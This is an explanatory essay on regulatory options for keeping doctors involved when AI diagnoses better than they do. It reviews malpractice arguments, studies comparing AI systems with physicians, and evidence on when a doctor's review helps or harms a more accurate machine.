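# Keeping doctors involved in diagnosis when machines do it better: the regulatory options

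## What is the dispute about?

Computer programs now read some medical images more accurately than specialists do. Legislators, courts and hospitals therefore have to decide whether a doctor must still take part in a diagnosis that a machine makes better alone. Much of the legal debate starts from *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, two law professors and a computer scientist. They predicted that malpractice law would push doctors out of parts of diagnosis and that diagnosis would eventually get worse, and they wanted the law changed to keep doctors involved.

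### A mammogram and its readers

Breast screening in the UK is one example. The National Health Service (NHS) invites women between 50 and 70 for a mammogram, an x-ray of the breast, every three years. Two readers, usually specialist radiologists, look at each scan (O'Hare, *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*). If they disagree, a further reading called arbitration determines whether to call the woman back for tests. A team from Google, several universities and the NHS ran Google's program on old scans of 115,973 women (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). They compared its results with those of the first human reader, and checked both against the women's outcomes over 39 months. The program caught 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first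 reader. It also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after the readers have passed the scan as normal.

When a report needs a single radiologist's signature, the signature changes nothing if the radiologist agrees with the program. If they disagree, the radiologist may overrule the program, although on these figures the program is more likely to find a cancer. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a companion experiment in which 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated between the program and a human reader. The pairs filtered out many false alarms, but they also overruled the program's correct decision to recall the patient in 93 cases of cancer.

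### How a diagnostic system learns

A diagnosis places a patient in a category that people have defined, such as "malignant tumour", based on symptoms, images and test results. Developers build a program like Google's with machine learning (ML), fitting it to examples instead of writing rules for diagnosis. Each example pairs an input, such as a scan, with a label, the answer attached to it. The program produces an answer for the input, and the training routine compares it with the label and adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the error. This process repeats over a very large collection of examples. Developers hold back some of the examples, perhaps a tenth, to test the program.

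Froomkin and colleagues note that the labels used to train machines in radiology are mostly the opinions of panels of physicians. When they wrote, few databases linked a scan to what later happened to the patient. Even a machine that outperforms radiologists may therefore depend on radiologists' judgments, so a shortage of human experts could become a problem for machine diagnosis too.

The program usually outputs a probability, and someone must choose the threshold above which it recommends a recall. An accuracy figure describes a program at one threshold, in one place. Google's team set the threshold separately for each of the five screening services in the study. When they later ran the program on current scans at 12 London sites, without letting it affect care, it recommended recalling more women than the human readers did. The researchers adjusted the threshold, but according to O'Hare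 the program's recall rate stayed higher.

### What sensitivity and specificity measure

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader correctly clears. cancer.fr, a French cancer-information site, gives the British results for both: the program had a sensitivity of 0.541 against 0.437 for the first human reader, and a specificity of 0.943 against 0.952. Applied to 10,000 women, of whom about 172 have a cancer by the study's count, those rates come to roughly this:

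| | First human reader | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 75 | 93 |
| Cancers missed | 97 | 79 |
| Healthy women flagged | 470 | 560 |

The program finds 18 more cancers but also produces about 90 more false alarms. Both sensitivities look poor because the study also counted cancers that surfaced up to 39 months later, many of them very hard to see on the original scan.

A shorter follow-up gives higher figures, and the comparison can come out differently with another program. ITNonline (2025), an imaging trade site, describes a study by Milch and colleagues that counted only cancers diagnosed within a year. Radiologists had a sensitivity of 88.6 per cent and a specificity of 93.3 per cent, compared with 74.4 and 86.3 per cent for the AI. Lowering the AI's threshold raised its sensitivity to 94 per cent, but it would then have recalled 41.8 per cent of all the women. Whether a machine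 is better therefore has to be established for each product and each task.

### Who looks at the scan

A human is in the loop when a clinician must review or approve each case before the machine's output takes effect. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the paper on the arbitration experiment, lists several uses of AI. Two of them keep a human in the loop, because a person still sees every scan whether the program replaces one of the two readers or advises a reader.

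With a human on the loop, the machine acts alone while people monitor it and step in for some cases. A screening service might let the program clear the scans it rates as low-risk and send the rest to radiologists.

The decision may also involve no human at all. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, to give a screening decision that no clinician has to confirm. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) says that the company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast scans without direct review by a radiologist. A service that uses this software may well keep people on the loop, but no radiologist checks the report that a woman with a normal scan receives.

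A doctor in the loop may also do very little. Froomkin and colleagues expect hospitals to keep a doctor as reviewer at first and then, to save money, to give each remaining doctor more and more cases, until the review shrinks to a basic reality check. They therefore insist on *meaningful* review, in which the clinician forms a judgment that can change the result. A carelessly drafted statute would also allow a formal sign-off.

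American hospital managers and radiologists are already arguing over whether the law should let AI read some images without a radiologist. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" at once if the rules permitted it (Radiology Business, *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists...*). Katz wants AI to do the first reading and radiologists to check only what it flags. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only readings "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Jack Brunner, Los Angeles County's head of radiology, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful (AuntMinnie, *ARRS: Radiology chief fires back over claim AI could replace radiologists*).

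Another hospital chief on Katz's panel, David Lubarsky, defended the machines by saying that, for women not at high risk, a negative result is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly everyone who comes for screening is healthy. A reader who cleared all 10,000 women in the table above would be right 98 per cent of the time. In the study that ITNonline describes, the radiologists' negative results were correct in 99.9 per cent of cases and the AI's in 99.8 per cent, although the AI missed more than twice as many cancers.

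### The argument of 2019

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this more likely than not caused the injury. The standard of care is the skill and care of a reasonably competent physician in the same field, and it changes as technology changes.

Froomkin and colleagues start from there and argue in four steps. They first argue that once a machine is demonstrably superior, courts will treat its use as part of the standard of care, and a hospital that relies on people instead will be exposed to liability whenever those people are wrong. This claim is contested. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz argues that a duty to adopt or rely on AI arises only where an institution has endorsed the system and doctors know enough about it to make an informed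 judgment.

In the second step, demand for the specialists falls for economic reasons. A diagnostic program is expensive to build but cheap to run on each additional patient, while a physician is expensive both to train and to employ. At first costs rise, because hospitals pay for the program and for the same number of doctors to double-check it. Hospitals save money only when they cut the doctors, and students then avoid a specialty with no future. Liability is only part of the pressure here, since cheap, accurate programs would appeal to hospitals and insurers even if no patient ever sued. So far the prediction has not come true for radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that machines would soon replace radiologists, but the number of radiologists in the US has grown since, as Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) points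 out.

Next, training data and oversight deteriorate, because too few experts remain to label new examples or notice the machine's mistakes. A commentator at Equitable Growth did not see a problem, reasoning that doctors define the categories and later judge whether a diagnosis was right, so nobody can remove them from the process. But the doctors who make that later judgment are largely the specialists whose numbers fall in the second step. The same commentator thought serious problems would start only when programs recommend treatments but cannot provide reasons. Froomkin and colleagues also consider treatment chosen by machines a more serious problem than diagnosis by machines.

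Their fourth step is the conclusion that the law should define the standard of care as a machine plus a physician who meaningfully reviews the diagnosis. They acknowledge that somebody must pay for both and that some patients may be unable to afford the result, and they admit to "more than enough of a whiff of the Luddite". They do not expect the rule to last for ever. They wrote for the United States, where medical provision is decentralised and much of the regulation comes through malpractice law. They suggest that an administrative order might be enough in a single-payer system such as Canada's.

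### Two assumptions

The argument assumes that the machine is clearly better. Froomkin and colleagues define this as a statistically significant advantage, meaning fewer false negatives or fewer false positives without more of the other. Google's mammography program does not quite fit, since it missed fewer cancers but raised slightly more false alarms. They saw that courts might also call such a machine superior but set the case aside as a distraction, although it may turn out to be the usual one.

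As long as a doctor and machine together diagnose better than the machine alone, ordinary malpractice law should require both, unless the cost is prohibitive, and no reform is needed. Once the doctor no longer adds accuracy, a rule that keeps the doctor involved needs a justification other than the accuracy of the current diagnosis. Under such a rule, today's patients would bear extra costs, and perhaps missed diagnoses, so that diagnosis stays good later.

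The other assumption is that machines will first replace consulting specialists who work away from the patient, such as radiologists and pathologists. An oncologist who would have asked a radiologist asks the program instead, and still treats the patient. This assumption avoids the older dispute over whether machines should care for patients with no physician present, but the dispute returns if a program issues its own reports or prescriptions.

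### The options

Froomkin and colleagues wanted a solution that would give patients the best care they can afford, let the health system keep some of the savings, leave medical research unharmed and guard against over-reliance on machines. They found none that did all of this. Six approaches are worth comparing, and some of them can be combined:

- Leave malpractice law as it is, and let courts, insurers and hospitals work out when a machine may stand in for a doctor.
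- Let patients choose a machine, a doctor or both.
- Change the standard of care, so that it demands a doctor's meaningful review or protects a doctor who overrules the machine.
- Require a clinician by statute, whatever a malpractice court would have said.
- Fund an expert corps, a permanent group of specialists who label data, audit the machines and do research while the machines handle routine diagnosis.
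- License autonomous AI to make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case.

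## Are machines better than doctors at diagnosis?

The choice between these options depends partly on how much better the machines are, and "better" can mean four things. A machine may diagnose more patients correctly overall. It may be better on every kind of case, so that no group of patients would be safer with a doctor. It may lead to better outcomes, such as fewer deaths. Or it may be better value for money, after counting the cost of the tests it orders and the false alarms it raises.

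As of late 2026, there is strong evidence that machines are more accurate than doctors on average at diagnosing difficult cases presented in writing, and fairly good evidence that they are more accurate at some image-reading tasks. The main comparisons do not show that machines are better in the other three senses. When one clinic used a machine with real patients, the doctors did as well as the machine.

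A machine can win on average and still be worse for some people. Suppose that 1,000 patients come to a hospital, and that 100 of them belong to a group that rarely appeared in the machine's training examples. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| | Patients | Machine correct | Doctor correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common group | 900 | 810 (90%) | 720 (80%) |
| Rare group | 100 | 60 (60%) | 80 (80%) |
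| Everyone | 1,000 | 870 (87%) | 800 (80%) |

The machine gets 70 more diagnoses right in total, but it misdiagnoses 40 people in the rare group, compared with the doctor's 20. The hospital would get the most diagnoses right, 890, by sending the rare group to doctors and everyone else to the machine. It can only do that if someone has measured the machine's accuracy on the rare group separately.

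### Difficult cases on paper

Much of the evidence in favour of machines comes from a series of puzzling cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published for about a century. In each, an expert who usually had no part in the patient's care reasons towards a diagnosis before the record gives the answer. Researchers have tested diagnostic programs on these cases since the late 1950s.

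Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, gave 377 recent cases to OpenAI's o3, a large language model, which is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to produce text. For each case, o3 wrote a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the diseases that might explain the findings. It put the correct disease first in 60 per cent of cases and in its top ten in 84 per cent. A second language model checked whether o3's list contained the published diagnosis, which was treated as correct. On a sample of earlier lists, this second model agreed with physicians 86 per cent of the time.

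The size of o3's lead over doctors depends on what the doctors could use. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) reports how 20 internal-medicine doctors did on 302 cases from the same series. Without aids, they put the correct disease first in 15.9 per cent of cases. One of the two doctors on each case then tried again with search engines and standard medical references, and the figure rose to 24.3 per cent. Buckley and colleagues used the higher figure as their baseline, which is fairer because doctors at work can look things up. On that comparison o3 is still more than twice as accurate, although the two sets of cases are not identical.

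McDuff and colleagues tested Google's AMIE, another language model, and the choice of baseline matters more in their study. AMIE put the correct disease first in 29.2 per cent of cases, which was 13 percentage points above the unaided doctors but only 5 above the doctors with search. However, the doctors could see the images and tables in each record, while AMIE received only the main text.

The broadest comparison is Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, which appeared in *Science*. Researchers at Harvard, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, Stanford and other institutions ran six experiments, mainly on o1-preview, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. Five used written cases:

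- On 143 of the *New England Journal* cases, o1-preview listed the correct disease in 78.3 per cent and put it first in 52 per cent. It also beat a human baseline on a subset of 101 cases.
- On 20 teaching cases, two physicians graded how well each answer set out its reasoning. The model earned full marks on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for senior doctors and 16 of 72 for doctors in training.
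- On five cases about what to do next for a patient, the model's median score was 89 per cent. Doctors who had reference works and internet search scored 34 per cent. The marking scheme came from 25 medical experts.
- On six diagnostic cases that nobody has ever released publicly, the model scored 97 per cent and doctors with the same kinds of aid scored 74 per cent. With so few cases, this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.055).
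- On five primary-care cases, the task was to estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test. An expert panel had set the reference answers from the medical literature. The estimates of 553 clinicians varied far more than the model's, and the model was clearly closer to the reference on a case of suspected heart disease.

The *New England Journal* cases are published, so the answers may have been in a model's training data. The researchers compared o1-preview's results on cases from before and after its training data ended. It scored 79.8 per cent on the older cases and 73.5 per cent on the newer ones, a difference too small to be evidence of memorisation.

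Most of the doctors' scores in these five experiments came from earlier studies of the same cases, not from side-by-side tests with the model. The doctors also could not consult colleagues or examine a patient. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The *Science* version omits the word "superhuman" and acknowledges in its discussion that the model's gains over earlier programs were not always robust.

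A harder test uses patients whose doctors have failed to find an answer. In a later version of their paper, Buckley and colleagues gave a newer model, GPT-5.4, the referral letters of 72 people who had applied to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme. The system named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases. But for most of the 72 patients, the network had only suggested a diagnosis from their records. Among the 26 whom its specialists had evaluated and diagnosed, the system was right in 13 cases.

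### Cases that the diagnostician must investigate

A written case already includes the relevant findings, whereas a doctor normally has to work out what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, turned 304 of the *New England Journal* cases into exercises that require these decisions. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The diagnostician, human or machine, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the findings, and it makes up plausible results for tests that the original doctors never ran. Another language model grades the final answer against the published one.

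Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diseases, another picks the tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth objects to expensive tests, and the last checks the panel's work for errors. Running on o3, the orchestrator reached 79.9 per cent accuracy at a low-cost setting and 85.5 per cent at its most accurate. Twenty-one general doctors from the US and UK tried the 56 most recent cases and averaged 19.9 per cent, with the best reaching 41 per cent.

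The researchers had barred these doctors from search engines, language models and all other outside resources because the answers were online. The doctors also spent only about 12 minutes on each case. The version published in *Science* in October 2026 makes a fairer comparison. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that the system was right in 83 per cent of cases, against 36 per cent for general physicians who could consult reference materials. The doctors' figure is much higher than before, but the machine is still more than twice as accurate, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) also reports.

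The experiment again compared the machine with generalists working alone. A family doctor who met one of these patients would probably refer them to a specialist, and Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is a single physician or a hospital team. The experiment shows that the machine draws on more medical knowledge than any one generalist can, which is an advantage where no specialist is available, but it is weaker evidence that the machine could replace specialists.

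The exercise also cannot measure how often the system finds a disease in someone who has none, because none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint. Without that measurement, even a perfect score would not show whether the system is superior in Froomkin and colleagues' sense.

Google's AMIE, a language model, was tested in more ordinary consultations. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature* in 2025, actors played patients in 159 scenarios from Canada, the UK and India, and typed their answers to either AMIE or a primary care doctor. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', judged against the diagnosis specified in each scenario. Specialist physicians assessing the conversations preferred AMIE on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26. Typing suits a language model better than it suits a doctor,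 who would normally see, hear and examine the patient.

Researchers still test much newer models in simulation. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares eight doctors with a clinical system called Doctorina and four general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. All of them worked on synthetic primary-care consultations in Polish, drawn from a set of 150. The researchers call for a trial of Doctorina in routine care at several centres.

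### Real patients

In their sixth experiment, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared the full version of OpenAI's o1 with two senior internal-medicine doctors, using the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department at Beth Israel. The model and the doctors each listed up to five diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other senior doctors graded the lists without knowing whether a doctor or the model had written them, and they could rarely guess. The table gives the share of cases in which the list contained the correct diagnosis or something very close.

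| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the doctors was largest when the least information was available. By admission, it was ahead of the better doctor by two patients out of 76, and the differences were significant only at the first two stages. The grading was also imprecise, since the two graders gave the same score only 54 per cent of the time.

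This is better evidence than the puzzles, because the patients were chosen at random and nobody had tidied up their records. But the doctors in the comparison, like the model, worked from text alone. They were not treating the patients and could not see how ill they looked. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept, and point out that emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, what to do at once and whether to admit the patient, and that naming the disease often comes later.

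*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, then tested AMIE in live care. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent but non-emergency complaints chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one. Ninety-eight of the patients then saw a clinician, usually a doctor. Evaluators rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses and plans without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6).

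So AMIE's lead over doctors in simulation disappeared. One likely reason is that these clinicians could examine the patient and order tests. Another is that they received the chat transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, although 16 of the 60 who returned a survey had not had a chance to read it. AMIE alone therefore tied with clinicians who often had its help, so the result may understate how well AMIE compares with a doctor working alone.

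The study also shows how hard it is to establish the correct diagnosis in everyday medicine. Three internists read each patient's chart eight weeks later and chose the most reasonable final diagnosis. AMIE's list had included that diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases and ranked it first in 56 per cent. But for 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis. Many urgent complaints go away by themselves, leaving only the clinician's opinion in the chart. For these 52 patients, AMIE's "accuracy" is its agreement with clinicians, and a machine cannot outperform doctors on that measure even if it is right more often than they are.

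### Images

Results for images vary more, even within breast screening. Google's program found more cancers than the first human reader, but radiologists beat a different program in the study by Milch and colleagues.

General language models were worse at images than at text in 2025. Buckley and colleagues tested o3 on 230 multiple-choice questions that each showed a picture and asked for the diagnosis. It answered 67 per cent correctly, including 76 per cent of those on skin conditions and 55 per cent of those on radiology. When it had only the images and tables from the *New England Journal* cases, it put the correct disease first in 19 per cent of them. The study did not give doctors the same picture tasks, so it does not show whether they would have done better. These models are also now more than a year old.

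Machines now have their largest measured leads over doctors in reasoning from a written history and test results, which is a large part of what general physicians do. This doesn't fit well with Froomkin and colleagues' assumption that machines would displace consulting specialists such as radiologists first.

### Which patients and which diseases

If a machine were better than doctors on every kind of case, a hospital could hand over a whole task without asking who might be worse off. Few of these studies are large enough to check whether that is true. McDuff and colleagues give separate results for four specialties, and AMIE did better than doctors using search in all of them. But its list included the correct disease in 61.6 per cent of 159 internal-medicine cases and only 45.5 per cent of 33 children's cases. Psychiatry had ten cases, too few to support any conclusion.

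Accuracy also matters more for some diseases than for others. Doctors call a diagnosis "cannot-miss" if the disease does serious harm when nobody thinks of it in time. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested whether o1-preview would list these diagnoses in 18 of their teaching cases, using only what staff would know at triage. It listed 92 per cent of them in the median case, which was not significantly better than senior doctors, doctors in training or an older model. Yet it had far outscored both groups of doctors on the quality of its written reasoning in the same set of cases, so an advantage on one measure does not necessarily carry over to the errors that matter most.

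Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues excluded people with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint from their comparison. They also required patients to have English as their primary language and to be able to use a device other than a mobile phone. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but the participants tended to be younger. The tie at that clinic may not hold for the patients who were missing.

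### Outcomes and cost

None of these studies assigned some patients to a machine and others to a doctor and then compared their health. A more accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes the treatment for the better and arrives in time. In breast screening, for example, finding an extra cancer benefits a woman only if earlier treatment helps her. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Peter Brodeur said that a model might name the right disease but "also suggest unnecessary testing that could expose a patient to harm".

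The evidence on value for money conflicts. Nori and colleagues priced every test from a large American health system's 2023 price list and added 300 dollars for each visit. The doctors spent an average of 2,963 dollars per case. The orchestrator spent about 2,400 dollars at its low-cost setting and 7,184 dollars at the setting that produced the headline accuracy of 85.5 per cent. On its own, o3 spent 7,850 dollars. The machine can therefore be cheaper or much more expensive than a doctor, depending on its settings. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) says that the system in the *Science* version also chose tests with lower estimated costs. These costs are simulated and exclude what a health system would spend on healthy people whom the machine wrongly suspected of being ill.

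With real patients, the doctors did better than AMIE. The evaluators at the Boston clinic rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004) than AMIE's, but saw no significant difference in safety. AMIE had drawn up its plans before anyone examined the patient, which may explain part of the gap. A hospital that wanted to save money by replacing doctors would need to know whether the gap remains when the machine has the same information as the doctors.

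## Does a doctor's review improve a better machine's diagnosis?

A doctor who reviews a machine's diagnoses will correct some of its mistakes and overturn some of its right answers. Patients benefit only if the corrections do more good than the wrong reversals do harm, and that becomes harder to achieve as the machine improves. In experiments where the machine was better than people, giving a person the final decision on every case lowered accuracy on average. Sending the doctor only selected cases looks more promising, though few trials have compared this approach with the machine working alone.

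### When a review helps

Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, the share of cases it diagnoses correctly. Let *c* be the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the doctor wrongly overturns. The final diagnosis is right if the machine was right and the doctor left its answer alone, or if the machine was wrong and the doctor put it right. So:

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

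The review helps if this comes to more than *a*, which happens when (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*. In other words, the doctor must correct more answers than he or she spoils. Rearranged, the condition is:

*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the machine gives for each wrong one. It is 4 for a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time, 9 at 90 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent.

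Suppose a doctor corrects 30 per cent of the machine's errors and overturns 5 per cent of its correct answers, so that *c*/*w* is 6. Over 1,000 cases, the same doctor has very different effects on different machines:

| Machine's accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct answers overturned | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 82% |
| 90% | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 88.5% |
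| 99% | 3 of 10 | about 50 of 990 | about 94% |

This doctor's review stops being useful once the machine's accuracy passes about 86 per cent. The doctor is as skilled as before, but has fewer errors to catch and more correct diagnoses to change wrongly.

A doctor who is less accurate than the machine can still improve its results if he or she can recognise the cases it gets wrong, as the first row may illustrate. The machine's greater accuracy therefore doesn't settle the question, and someone has to measure *c* and *w*. Both may also differ from one machine to another, since the cases that a very good program still gets wrong could be the ones that doctors find hardest too.

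The formula treats all errors as equally bad, though some are worse than others. One remedy is to apply it separately to people with the disease and people without it. In the British arbitration experiment, the readers removed false alarms but also overruled correct recalls, and a single accuracy figure would not show these effects separately.

### People and machines together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and people recruited online, and many of the tasks were outside medicine. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare such different tests, the researchers expressed every difference in performance in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

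People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were stronger than AI, but fell short of AI alone by 0.54 where AI was stronger. In more than 95 per cent of the set-ups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a doctor would under a law that requires a doctor to approve each case.

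Cabrera and colleagues tested people on two tasks, using AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. To improve on the AI's 73 per cent and reach 90, the people identifying birds must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

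Most of that research used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, published in October 2026, the same team analysed studies of generative AI, the category that includes large language models (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the figures, and the team checked small samples of the work. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 54 experiments had also tested AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. So the pattern also holds for generative AI, although it is still an average over very different tasks.

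Medical studies have found similar results. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 clinical studies in 2025 and found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that the two together outperformed either alone less often than expected. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2025 review, also of 52 studies, in which teams of clinicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone.

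Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, covers 140 studies from 2015 to 2025, most of which reported benefits for human-AI teams. This is compatible with the earlier finding if those benefits are gains over doctors working alone. A hospital needs that comparison to decide whether to buy a program, but a legislator deciding whether to require a doctor needs to know how the team compares with the machine alone.

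There were still few trials of language models in mid-2025. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies. Two of them measured accuracy, and their combined results were too imprecise to show whether doctors did better with a model than without one. Across two studies that scored diagnosis and management together, doctors with a model scored about 5 percentage points higher.

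In the best-known of these trials, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, and graded their lists of possible diseases, use of the evidence and next steps. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for doctors with only the usual resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

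These doctors, however, had to work out what to ask the tool rather than review a finished diagnosis. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced generative system. So part of the gap may come from unfamiliarity, which practice would fix, and only part from bad judgment about the model's answers.

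### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. Automation bias lowers *c* in the formula.

Dratsch and colleagues tested it on 27 radiologists, in a study that *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest experimental estimate. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

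| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall, if 70% of suggestions are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the formula to the error rate in those 40 scans. Anyone who had copied every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, by about one point. A real product should be wrong much less often than this invented one, but that would make it harder for radiologists to improve on its ratings, because there would be more correct ratings that they could change to wrong ones.

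Automation bias also affects real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians rejected most of the wrong readings but accepted them in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Training does not remove automation bias. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received sound recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate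 errors in three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

After statistical adjustment, the doctors given flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower for their reasoning than those given sound advice. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group.

This is strong evidence that bad advice misleads even doctors who have learned to expect it. It is weaker evidence that their review was worthless, because the advice they received was right in only half the cases and they were right in three quarters. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, they must have got about 62 per cent of the cases with flawed advice right. If the sound advice always listed the right disease first, doctors went wrong in 9.5 per cent of the cases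 where it was correct. These rough figures give a ratio of *c* to *w* of about 6.5, so review by doctors like these would improve the diagnoses of a machine that was right less than about 87 per cent of the time and worsen those of a more accurate one. Errors that researchers plant may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

Warnings about a model's reliability can help doctors who use its advice. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from a newer ChatGPT model, again with errors in three. Doctors who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. Three other language models produced the ratings, so the checking was partly automated.

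### Rejecting right answers

Doctors can also trust a machine too little, which raises *w*. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. According to Medical Economics, about three quarters of the studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

In a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar, who leads a medical AI laboratory at Harvard, said that the laboratory's team had asked 227 radiologists to interpret chest x-rays. The AI outperformed 78 per cent of them on one measure of accuracy and 90 per cent on another. Yet the radiologists did no better on average with the AI's help, because they gave its output too little weight.

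A single doctor can make both mistakes, overruling the machine when it is right and following it when it is wrong. Telling doctors to be more sceptical would raise both *c* and *w*, and telling them to trust the machine would lower both. Review improves only if doctors get better at telling the machine's right answers from its wrong ones.

Doctors need time to review a diagnosis. The participants in Goh and colleagues' trial spent nearly nine minutes on each case, and Qazi and colleagues allowed more than twelve. If Froomkin and colleagues are right that each remaining reviewer will get more and more cases, hospitals that want to save money will allow less. None of these experiments varied the caseload, so its effect can only be inferred. Hurried doctors would probably catch fewer errors. If they went on overriding the machine at the same rate, they would do more harm than before. If they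 stopped overriding it altogether, *c* and *w* would both be zero, and the hospital would be paying for reviews that never changed a diagnosis.

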